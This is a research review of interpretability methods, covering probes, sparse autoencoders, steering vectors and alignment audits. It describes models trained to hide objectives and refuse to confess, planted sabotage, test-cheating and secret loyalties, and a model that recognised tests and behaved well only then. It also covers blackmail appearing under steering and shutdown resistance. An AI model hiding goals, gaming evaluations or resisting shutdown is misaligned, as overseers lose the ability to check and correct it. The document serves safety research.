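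Several apparent advantages of SAEs disappeared when the team put more effort into simple methods. The team used one SAE feature to find wrong labels in a popular dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but they could also find bad data and misleading cues with simpler methods, such as looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe is most active. SAE probes also seemed better at combining evidence from many tokens, but this advantage disappeared when the team compared them with probes that learn which tokens to attend to.

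In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of kinds not used in training, including new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmful text innocent, such as asking for synonyms of its key words. The team expected SAE probes to do better on these prompts because a probe with only a few features is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

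Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. Probes on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features did nearly as well as linear probes on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the team had predicted. The team suspected it had trained its SAEs on too few real conversations, but further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

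Some of the loss occurred because the SAEs discarded information that the task needed. Linear probes trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations had an AUROC on unfamiliar prompts 0.048 lower than that of probes trained on the original activations. With the retrained SAE, the difference was 0.039.

Smith and colleagues point out that the comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs, because they had used an SAE to help clean the data. Early on, they noticed an SAE feature for question marks that separated the two halves of their data almost by itself, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would probably have learned them too and done worse on new prompts. Smith and colleagues think simpler methods might have found the same flaws.

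The baseline's score of 0.999 also left room for a gain of at most 0.001, so the experiment could show only a tie or a loss for SAEs. The team was still willing to count a score close to the baseline as encouraging if the method was genuinely different.

The team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because of these results. Other groups had also found similar problems with probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and the successes seemed narrow. One of the clearer successes was stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for searching text), a simple concept that an SAE can easily capture. Smith and colleagues kept SAEs as one tool among others, especially for investigating strange behaviour, but wrote that the field had probably invested too much in them.

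Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic did find a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse of biology. Their method took each feature's highest value in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread out. But in experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, this method did not consistently beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to.

### Probes that monitor Gemini

The negative results for SAEs were also good results for ordinary probes, and by early 2026 Google was using probes to monitor its Gemini models for misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying research on requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests closely resemble ordinary questions about security and programming, so a monitor can easily block legitimate users.

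The strongest baseline had a language model read each prompt and decide whether it was an attack. This works well, but if that model is as capable as the one being monitored, it could double the cost of running the service. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed.

Kramár and colleagues measured errors as a weighted combination of missed attacks and false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic. Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and better than the smaller Flash-Lite, for less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also tried eight other prompts for the language models and found no significant improvement, so the baseline was not obviously weak.

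The probe can also be combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so that the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars were wide. One such combination beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The probe therefore mainly saves money, which a comparison of accuracy alone would have missed.

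The probes needed a lot of work before they were fit for use. Those trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones, partly because many probes average their score over all the tokens. If 50 tokens of a 50,000-token prompt are harmful and each scores 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.001. The team's new designs use the highest score of any single token or short stretch of text, so a short harmful passage can still trigger them. Training on long prompts would also have helped, but at more than ten times the training cost.

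Even with these probes, attackers who adapt to the monitor get through about as often as before, and jailbreaks and long conversations remain difficult.

The team trained many probes from different random starting points and kept those that performed best on separate validation data. For some designs, it left the search to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes programs and improves them automatically. The team didn't have to establish what the probes' directions represent before using them, and this work is evidence that the probes are useful, not evidence of what those directions represent.

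Access to a model's activations doesn't always help predict its behaviour. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, AI agents had to predict how changes to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript.

### Were the tasks badly chosen?

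Marks thinks interpretability had little chance of outperforming other methods on some of these tasks. Ordinary machine learning is very good at turning examples of desired behaviour into a model that behaves that way. If researchers can easily observe a problem and collect examples of it, Marks expects training or prompting to solve it better than interpretability. This covers most work on steering with example data and most attempts to build accurate classifiers.

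Marks's more specific objection to the harmful-request experiment was that even a perfect SAE, with a clear feature for every concept in the model, might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. He would consider the test fairer if a person chose which features the probe could use, based on an understanding of them, as in SHIFT.

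Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the decision rested on many results and on known faults in SAEs, such as missing features. People also need to detect harmful intent, so if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason. Nanda argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they outperform other methods.

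Both can be right because they assess different claims. Marks's objection makes a failed SAE probe weaker evidence about what SAEs represent. Smith and colleagues concede something similar when they suggest, among other explanations, that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts or that their SAEs may have failed to learn the concepts cleanly. But none of these explanations would make the SAE probe a better detector, so the claim that it is a useful tool fails on this task.

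Marks suggests looking for problems where people can't collect the right data or judge the model's behaviour. Suppose all the chest X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. A classifier may learn to recognise the hospital instead of pneumonia, and fixing the data could mean moving sick patients. If researchers could find and remove whatever the classifier uses to identify the hospital, they would not need the missing X-rays. Finding a goal that a model conceals from its auditors might be another such problem.

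One commenter doubted that these obstacles would arise often in practice, since a team willing to put serious effort into interpretability could put the same effort into creating better data. This objection applies to the gendered biographies, where Marks says SHIFT would certainly lose an unrestricted contest because anyone could write some biographies of female professors and male nurses.

Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested is Google DeepMind's example of a steering task for which better data are harder to get. Developers want to know how a model behaves when it thinks a situation is real. They could write more realistic tests or fine-tune the model on them, but a more capable model may notice subtler signs that a test is artificial. Steering doesn't require a perfectly realistic test, so it may keep working when the other methods stop. The team used this as an example of a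 well-chosen problem partly because the experiment was on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the best available stand-ins for the future models the team cares about.

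## Testing claims that a tool helps auditors

Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 during an audit, an investigation of a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. Tools for audits need a different kind of test from detectors, which have one job and can be scored on labelled examples. An auditor doesn't know in advance what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. The outcome also depends on who uses the tool, since one person may follow up a clue that another ignores. With a real model, researchers usually can't look up the right answer afterwards.

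The baseline for an auditing tool is how well an equally skilled auditor does with the same model and the same amount of time but without the tool. To have a known answer to check against, researchers usually plant a behaviour in a model, which they then call a model organism, and see whether auditors who know nothing about the behaviour can find it.

### The search for a planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit of a Claude model with a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a program that grades answers during training, and a language model can learn to exploit its faults. The audit went roughly as follows:

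1. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. They trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.
3. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective investigated the model.
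4. The researchers compared the teams' conclusions with the objective they had planted.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded in their audits. The teams' methods included SAEs, unusual ways of prompting the model and searches of a dataset the researchers had given them. The result is good evidence that an audit can succeed, but weak evidence for any one tool, because there were so few teams and they used so many methods. For example, nobody knows how many teams would have succeeded without SAEs.

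Google DeepMind admired the study but pointed out that a small fraction of the dataset consisted of obviously suspicious training documents. Some of the solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate text search, which might not work on a model whose faults can't be traced to such documents.

Later work supports this criticism. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced AI agents that can carry out the same audit, so researchers could repeat it many times. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data without them. The team worries that the SAE was mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

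### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wanted a tool that would work without the training data. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The team trains both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, and measures success by

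variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8 on this measure. The text doesn't have to be true to score well, and it often includes invented details. The team therefore looks for themes that recur across several tokens rather than relying on single statements.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) helps an auditor find a model's hidden objective. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the auditor with different sets of tools, and another model graded its reports. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the objective 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

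This is a proper comparison because the auditor, the target and the grading were the same with and without the tool. The team also trained the NLA only on generic data, which largely answers the objection about searching. The NLA started as a copy of the target model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented documents, but the same would be true in an audit of a real model.

Two other choices make the result less certain. The team read activations from a layer where earlier research on the same model had found a feature for reward-model faults. NLAs trained on a later layer produced text about individual preferences but never about reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The team also changed the grading rules because they thought the old ones undervalued evidence from inside the model. The new rules favour tools that produce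 such evidence, though the change may well be fair.

The gain also depended on which training data the auditor could search. When it could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, it did well and the NLA added nothing. When it could search all the training data, it mostly looked in the wrong part, and the NLA helped. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found in either case, but mainly helped it connect them to a common cause.

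A better reconstruction score doesn't always mean a more useful NLA. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested them throughout training. Every score improved over the first 100 steps. By step 500 the reconstructions were still improving, but the NLAs had become worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a maths problem. Google DeepMind had reached a similar conclusion about reconstruction error in SAEs.

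Bazzani and Mossing also show why the baseline needs a good auditor. Qwen was better at identifying a writer's age group or native language from the NLA's texts than from the writing itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both read only the writing, so someone who could use Opus would have less to gain from the NLA.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

An audit of one model can't establish how well a tool works on others. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and cheating on programming tests. They trained each behaviour into the model in four ways, which gave 56 models, and trained all of them not to confess their behaviour. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could write 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses about the behaviour. An audit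 succeeded if any guess was right. The team ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tools.

An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools were black-box, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. In all three versions, a second language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers to the agent. These tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

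White-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, helped less. They did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, agents with white-box tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than agents that could only chat. Steering models towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because they confessed to faults they didn't have, which wasted the agent's time.

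One of Sheshadri and colleagues' main findings is that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent, which they call a "tool-to-agent gap". One planted behaviour was writing programs that passed a few known tests without solving the problem. SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also never used one of the prompting tools in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. A more capable auditor might have done better with the same tools, so each score depends on both the tool and the auditor.

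A single success can also look better than it is when the tool isn't compared with alternatives. On some of the models, the agent noticed a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits without special tools, in 8 of 16 with SAEs, and in 15 of 16 with either of two black-box tools. A case study that left out the black-box tools would make SAEs look impressive.

AuditBench measures how often agents find a fault that is there, but auditors also need to know how often they would accuse an innocent model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included innocent models in a test of Anthropic's own audits. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company, and correctly cleared two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, which made them easier to catch. Two innocent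 models are also very few. If an audit wrongly accused 78% of innocent models, it would still clear both about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.78)² ≈ 0.05

### When a model can explain itself

A white-box tool may seem useful only because nobody asked the model properly. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the "elicitation confounder" and present a benchmark designed to remove it. They trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule. Each rule used one to four of ten facts about the case. They trained a third of the models to explain their rule truthfully and a third to give a false explanation, and gave the rest no training in explaining.

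Every auditor received the same ten decisions and tried to predict other decisions by the model. Some also received the model's own explanation or the output of one tool. The table shows the percentage of decisions the auditors predicted correctly. Relevance patching works backwards through the network to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer.

| What the auditor received besides ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
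|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing (a simple program instead of a language model) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model to explain itself was the best method when its explanations were truthful and slightly harmful when they were not. Relevance patching gave results 3.7 to 6.4 points better than the ten decisions alone, while SAE features and circuit tracing didn't reliably help.

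The program in the last row makes the gain from relevance patching look smaller. It looks for simple rules that fit the ten decisions and takes a vote among them, without access to the model's internals. It achieved between just under half and nearly all of that gain, though it had the advantage of assuming the right kind of rule.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

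Here I is the information the tool's output gives about a decision beyond what the auditor already has. If I is zero, so is the gain, but this limit applies only to an auditor who makes perfect use of the evidence. A real auditor can benefit from a tool that highlights something already in the ten decisions, so an improvement doesn't prove that the tool found information available only inside the model.

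### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Planting a behaviour gives researchers a known answer, but how hard the behaviour is to find depends on how they planted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but white-box tools still worked much better on some of these models than on others.

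Researchers usually add the quirk after all other training is finished. When Szablewski and colleagues instead mixed it into part of the model's original training, which is more realistic, the tools often did worse. The tools did far worse on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. No training method was consistently the easiest for the tools across all the quirks, tools and base models, so researchers can't correct for the training method by subtracting a fixed amount from a tool's score.

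Behaviours that nobody planted may be harder still. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and found its causes by editing the prompts. For example, when explaining a function called randomNum(max, min), Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

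Agents predicted the effects of such edits no better with NLAs, SAEs or a third activation-reading tool than from the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the NLA's texts explicitly connected them in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier because they leave an anomaly. If a model is hiding a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept active in the model but absent from the prompt. In the randomNum case, the cause was already in the prompt, along with many things that made no difference. Their test is only a stand-in for a real audit, though, because anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens, and auditors most need interpretability tools when no such check exists.

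### Audits with no answer key

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Interpretability researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to build a steering vector for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

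Compared with the obvious baseline, the same model on the same tests without steering, the tool made a large difference. The 8% is harder to interpret. Removing the model's suspicion may have revealed how it would behave in real use. But the vector may also have contained something related to good behaviour, so that subtracting it made the model behave worse. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but calls it an important confounder to check for.

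Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail anyone, so suppressing talk about tests does not automatically cause blackmail. However, those vectors may have stopped the model from voicing its suspicion without removing it, or the vector that did produce blackmail may have changed something else as well. A more decisive control would be to steer with that last vector in situations the model already takes to be real. If the vector only removes suspicion, it should make little difference there, but if it adds misalignment, behaviour should get worse there too.

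In related checks on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for suspicion the model did not express. Steering the model towards awareness of being tested increased the signs of suspicion in the NLA's texts on all six sets of tests they tried, and steering away from it reduced them. This is weaker support than it seems, because steering changes the activations that the NLA describes. The result also doesn't show whether the steering adds misalignment.

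Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic is a more independent check because it doesn't involve editing the activations directly. The signs of suspicion fell or stayed the same on all eleven sets of tests, though several of the differences were within the noise. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts these checks as evidence that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. This is a weaker claim than saying the NLA's text accurately describes what the model believes.

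On 10 of 16 sets of tests, the NLA's output indicated in more than 5% of transcripts that the model suspected it was being tested. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. But on the blackmail test, the NLA detected less suspicion than the model expressed, partly because the team ran the NLA on only 50 tokens per transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a probe, or asking the model afterwards, might also work. They argue that a question could prompt the model to work out something it had not noticed earlier, and that a deceptive model might lie. These are good reasons to want another method, but measuring how much the NLA adds would require comparing it directly with probes and questioning.

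Google DeepMind's study of shutdown resistance also had no known correct answer to check against, but it didn't need a white-box tool. White-box methods would have taken substantial resources on a model as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the team started with the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about priorities. Clarifying the priorities in the prompt stopped the resistance. Changing the prompt tested this explanation causally, so a more complicated tool would have added little.

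Reading a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what matters. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in models. With black-box tools, it was much more successful when a model's written reasoning openly used the bias (a correlation of 0.79). White-box tools are therefore more promising for detecting suspicion that a model doesn't express than for detecting confusion that it describes plainly.

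### Credit for a correct hypothesis

Anthropic uses NLAs mostly to suggest hypotheses, which it tries to confirm by other means. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the NLA's texts described the user as a Russian speaker long before the model replied in Russian, and before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

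Once the researchers had found the faulty data, they could accept the explanation without trusting the NLA. It is still unclear whether they would have thought of the explanation without it. Karvonen and colleagues report that in all four published case studies of this kind, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The people who wrote those descriptions already knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. A correct guess is also less useful if somebody has to check twenty wrong ones along with it.

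One way to credit a tool is to measure the work it saves. Suppose an auditor without the tool has ten plausible hypotheses, one of which is right, and each takes a day to test. On average, finding the right one takes 5.5 days. Suppose the tool suggests one hypothesis to test first, which is right with probability q. If it is wrong, the auditor has lost a day and still has to work through the original ten.

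expected days with the tool = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 6.5 = 6.5 − 5.5q

If the tool is right half the time, the auditor needs 3.75 days and saves 1.75. If it is right less than about 18% of the time, it wastes more time than it saves. Even a perfect tool saves no time if the auditor would have tested the right hypothesis first anyway. A tool deserves the most credit when it suggests a correct hypothesis that an equally skilled auditor would never have considered.

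A team can't estimate q from a handful of successful case studies, because these leave out the false leads. It would have to record every hypothesis the tool suggested over a series of audits, right or wrong, and ask auditors without the tool to write down their hypotheses before anyone knew the answer.

A tool with a high q might not be reading the cause from the activations, though it would save the auditor the same number of days either way. An NLA's text comes from a language model, which could infer a likely explanation from a few hints, much as Opus did from a description.

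## Whether one standard can stand in for the other

A tool can save an auditor days of work without showing how the network produced a behaviour. Samuel Marks thinks success on a task is still good evidence of understanding. If that evidence were sufficient, claims about how a network works wouldn't need a separate test.

### Usefulness as evidence of truth

Marks worries that an insight about a network may be illusory or unimportant. His example of an illusory insight is a saliency map that looks just as convincing on a network with random weights. Researchers now know to run that control, but they developed many of their controls after an illusion had fooled people. When someone makes a new type of claim, it takes a while before anyone knows how to test it.

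As an example of an unimportant insight, Marks imagines that a rounding problem makes GPT-2's embedding of the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times larger than it should be, with no noticeable effect on the model's behaviour. The finding would be true, but nobody could use it. Real progress can also be too small for its goal. Some neuroscientists have long hoped for a truth serum, and their field has probably made some progress towards one, but as far as Marks knows, it has produced nothing that works better than alcohol.

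Marks answers both worries by proposing that researchers use the insight to solve a problem, even a toy one, that nobody else can solve. An illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it, and an insight that beats the best baseline is less likely to be trivial. He claims only that success is evidence, and he wants more researchers, but not all, to provide it.

How strong the evidence is depends on how often an illusory insight would succeed too. Suppose that 30% of findings are real, that a method based on a real finding beats the best baseline 40% of the time, and that one based on an illusory finding does so 10% of the time. The share of real findings is then:

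among those that win: (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.19 ≈ 0.63

among those that lose: (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.81 ≈ 0.22

With these numbers, a win doubles the probability that a finding is real, while a loss lowers it only from 30% to 22%. A referee who accepted only findings that won would reject 60% of the real findings, and more than a third of the findings they accepted would be false.

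The Google DeepMind team thinks tasks like these address only one of Marks's worries. In its view, the tasks help researchers find true insights but not necessarily important ones, so the team also wants each task linked to a larger safety goal. Marks accepts that people may still ask why a toy application matters.

### A vector that works for the wrong reason

Suppose a model's later layers set the politeness of an answer by adding two activations, a + b. Its earlier layers control politeness only through a, and b is always 0. A steering vector that adds 2 to a makes the answers more polite, and a vector that adds 2 to b has the same effect. Someone who found only the vector for b would have a good tool but could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model normally uses b to control politeness.

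Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general version of this argument. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in a layer's activations change the model's output. If v is a steering vector and v₀ is a direction with no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

In the politeness example, v is (2, 0) and v₀ is (−2, 2), which lowers a by as much as it raises b. Adding them gives (0, 2), the vector for b.

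The proof relies on a linear approximation, which is accurate only for weak steering. J also differs between prompts, so a direction with no effect on one prompt may affect another. Researchers could therefore sometimes tell two vectors apart by trying more prompts.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested this on two models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each of five traits, such as formality, they built a steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and added a random direction at right angles to it. Classifiers rated the models' answers for the trait, and the ratings with and without the extra direction differed by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. They also compared each vector with one made by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. The two vectors were between about 72 and 123 degrees apart, yet the ratings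 never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

These small differences are informative only if each vector changes the answers a lot compared with no steering, and there is some reason to doubt that. Principal component analysis finds a line but doesn't determine which way the vector should point along it. Under the linear approximation, reversing the vector would reverse its effect. Unless the researchers chose the signs to fit, ten close matches out of ten suggest that some of the vectors had little effect. The theoretical point doesn't depend on these experiments. Makelov and colleagues found better evidence for it in GPT-2, where a direction worked through a dormant pathway.

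Joshi and colleagues call a working steering vector a "control handle". To show that the vector is also the variable the model uses, researchers would need evidence that it works in other settings, affects only the concept in question, and combines with the rest of the computation as that variable should. Showing that the vector outperforms a prompt would not establish any of these properties.

### A true mechanism with no advantage

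The circuit that closes quotation marks in OpenAI's weight-sparse models has unusually good causal support, but that support doesn't show that the circuit is useful. A programmer who wants matching quotation marks can already use an ordinary code editor.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) provides a less obvious example. It examined whether edits to a fact work better in the places where causal tracing finds that fact. Causal tracing is a way of finding where a model stores a fact. Researchers garble part of a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brings the answer back. Once the choice of layer was taken into account, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in how well edits worked.

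Restoring those activations still brings the answer back. But the editing result counts against the stronger claim that the fact is stored there, since changing a fact where it is stored should work better than changing it elsewhere. A failed application can therefore be evidence about a description, but researchers have to work out which version of the description it contradicts.

### What a proxy task has to rule out

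Joshi and colleagues object to judging interpretability only by proxy tasks. They argue that success on a proxy task supports conclusions about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal.

For example, if a model makes most of its errors on history questions, an error monitor that only detects history questions could beat a baseline on today's test, and so could one that detects the model's doubt. If the next model is good at history and bad at chemistry, only the monitor that detects doubt will keep working.

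Joshi and colleagues argue that SAE probes failed on unfamiliar data because the training data did not determine which features should carry over. They consider the failure predictable, but they have yet to show that their framework can predict such failures in advance.

They also suggest that some tasks require more information about the mechanism than others. A yes-or-no classifier needs only a representation in which a straight boundary separates the two classes. Steering may need the right group of dimensions for a concept, and editing a fact needs the individual variables. By this account, someone can build a classifier without answering most questions about the mechanism.

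Sometimes a developer can test a tool directly in the conditions that matter, as Google did with its misuse probes on very long prompts. That isn't possible for models that don't exist yet, or for deception that nobody can check. In these cases, a claim that a tool will keep working needs support from a descriptive claim, which needs its own evidence.

### Understanding as a goal

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, but the post is a personal view.

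Gao argues that understanding a model helps people choose between explanations that are hard to tell apart by its behaviour, such as whether it is scheming. Similarly, a programmer using a debugger may discover several wrong assumptions at once, while making the program print messages gives only a few clues at a time. Gao also expects future systems to be very different from today's, and thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

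Gao proposes to measure progress by testing the explanations themselves. To test a description of a feature, researchers would replace the feature's activations with ones predicted from the description and check whether the model still performs as well. To test a circuit, they would use causal scrubbing or something better. The strictest tests Gao knows of give every existing technique "precisely zero", so for now researchers use weaker tests and try to move to stricter ones. For example, the 2022 study of the indirect-object circuit replaced ablated components with their averages over similar sentences, while OpenAI's newer work used averages over all the training text. The newer test is slightly stricter because its averages don't contain information specific to the task.

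A team that adopts a stricter test may work hard for a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones, so Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour. A task baseline would be a poor measure of this kind of progress, because a circuit could become much more faithful over several years without ever being more useful than a prompt.

Internal tests can also mislead. Drori's search found a small, accurate circuit for a nonsense rule, and Google DeepMind reduced the error of its SAEs without learning what the improvement was useful for. Gao expects researchers to find flaws in their tests and replace them, which is reasonable as long as failing a new test counts against a result that passed the old one.

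In the leading critical comment on the post, the commenter asks what "full understanding" means. If it means that one person could answer any question about a model, the commenter considers it unattainable, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Having plenty of time for each question wouldn't help enough, because the person would still have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. A more modest goal would be answers much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this goal, but notes that it is hard in practice because some components take over when others are removed and some work against the right answer. The commenter also doubts that this goal still counts as ambitious.

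These are good objections to promising complete understanding, though the commenter still wants most of this research to continue. They don't affect the tests for narrower claims, because a claim about, say, how a model closes quotation marks can pass or fail whether or not anyone could ever understand the whole model.

Another commenter sees a limit to the pragmatic approach. If developers use a tool's readings to decide how to change a model, they may end up favouring models in which the tool misses what it is meant to detect. A tool that beats every baseline today could then lose its advantage. The commenter hopes that deeper understanding would be harder to evade and would let developers correct the cause of a problem, but this is a forecast about methods that don't exist yet.

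### Curiosity without a task

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, thinks some questions are worth pursuing even without a practical reason. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) divides the lab's work into detecting when a model's internal knowledge differs from its output, helping people learn from AI, and studying what it means to think. Bau considers helping people learn the most important, but also defends the study of thinking with a story about Galileo.

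In 1609, Galileo made a telescope with glass from Murano, where craftsmen were already making spectacles. He showed the Venetian Senate that people could use it to see ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, for no practical purpose, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau believes AI offers a similar opportunity because people now have a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart.

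A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity wasn't idle, since he hoped to inform the great scientific debates of his time. Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others. This brings Bau's position closer to Google DeepMind's, although DeepMind judges importance by safety and Bau does not.

The story also illustrates the two standards. The demonstration for the Senate compared the telescope with the naked eye on a task the senators cared about. It gave people a reason to trust the telescope, because they could wait for a ship to arrive and check what they had seen. But establishing that Jupiter has moons required repeated observations of Jupiter, and looking at ships could not replace them.

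### Does asking for results discourage exploration?

The commenter who brought up Newton and Darwin under DeepMind's post argued that thinking about impact can steer people away from important discoveries. The commenter thought that considering only plans expected to work within ten years would create a sense of scarcity and tension among researchers. One person who disagreed replied that the vast majority of progress comes from less ambitious steps, and another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI research that created today's risks.

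Potts gives examples of understanding that led to better methods. The discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to the usual design of language models. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In another example, image models had been storing general information in patches of plain background, and giving them a few spare tokens for this purpose, called register tokens, improved them. These examples show that research driven by curiosity can lead to better methods, but we can't tell from them how often it does, because they are all successes.

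Marks has less patience with research that never leads to an application. In a dialogue he wrote, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, has to justify his work to the head of AT&T. A commenter thought Shannon's best argument was the theory's elegance. Marks replied that elegance isn't a strong reason for hope if a theory has gone a reasonable time without being useful in any field.

DeepMind recommends limiting exploration rather than forbidding it. Researchers who haven't found a task after two weeks can set themselves one more time limit. The limit can be longer in areas like designing new architectures, where results take longer. Members of the team disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. The team's evidence that there is already too much is thin, and it admits that it is hard to tell whether too many researchers are working on ambitious reverse-engineering.

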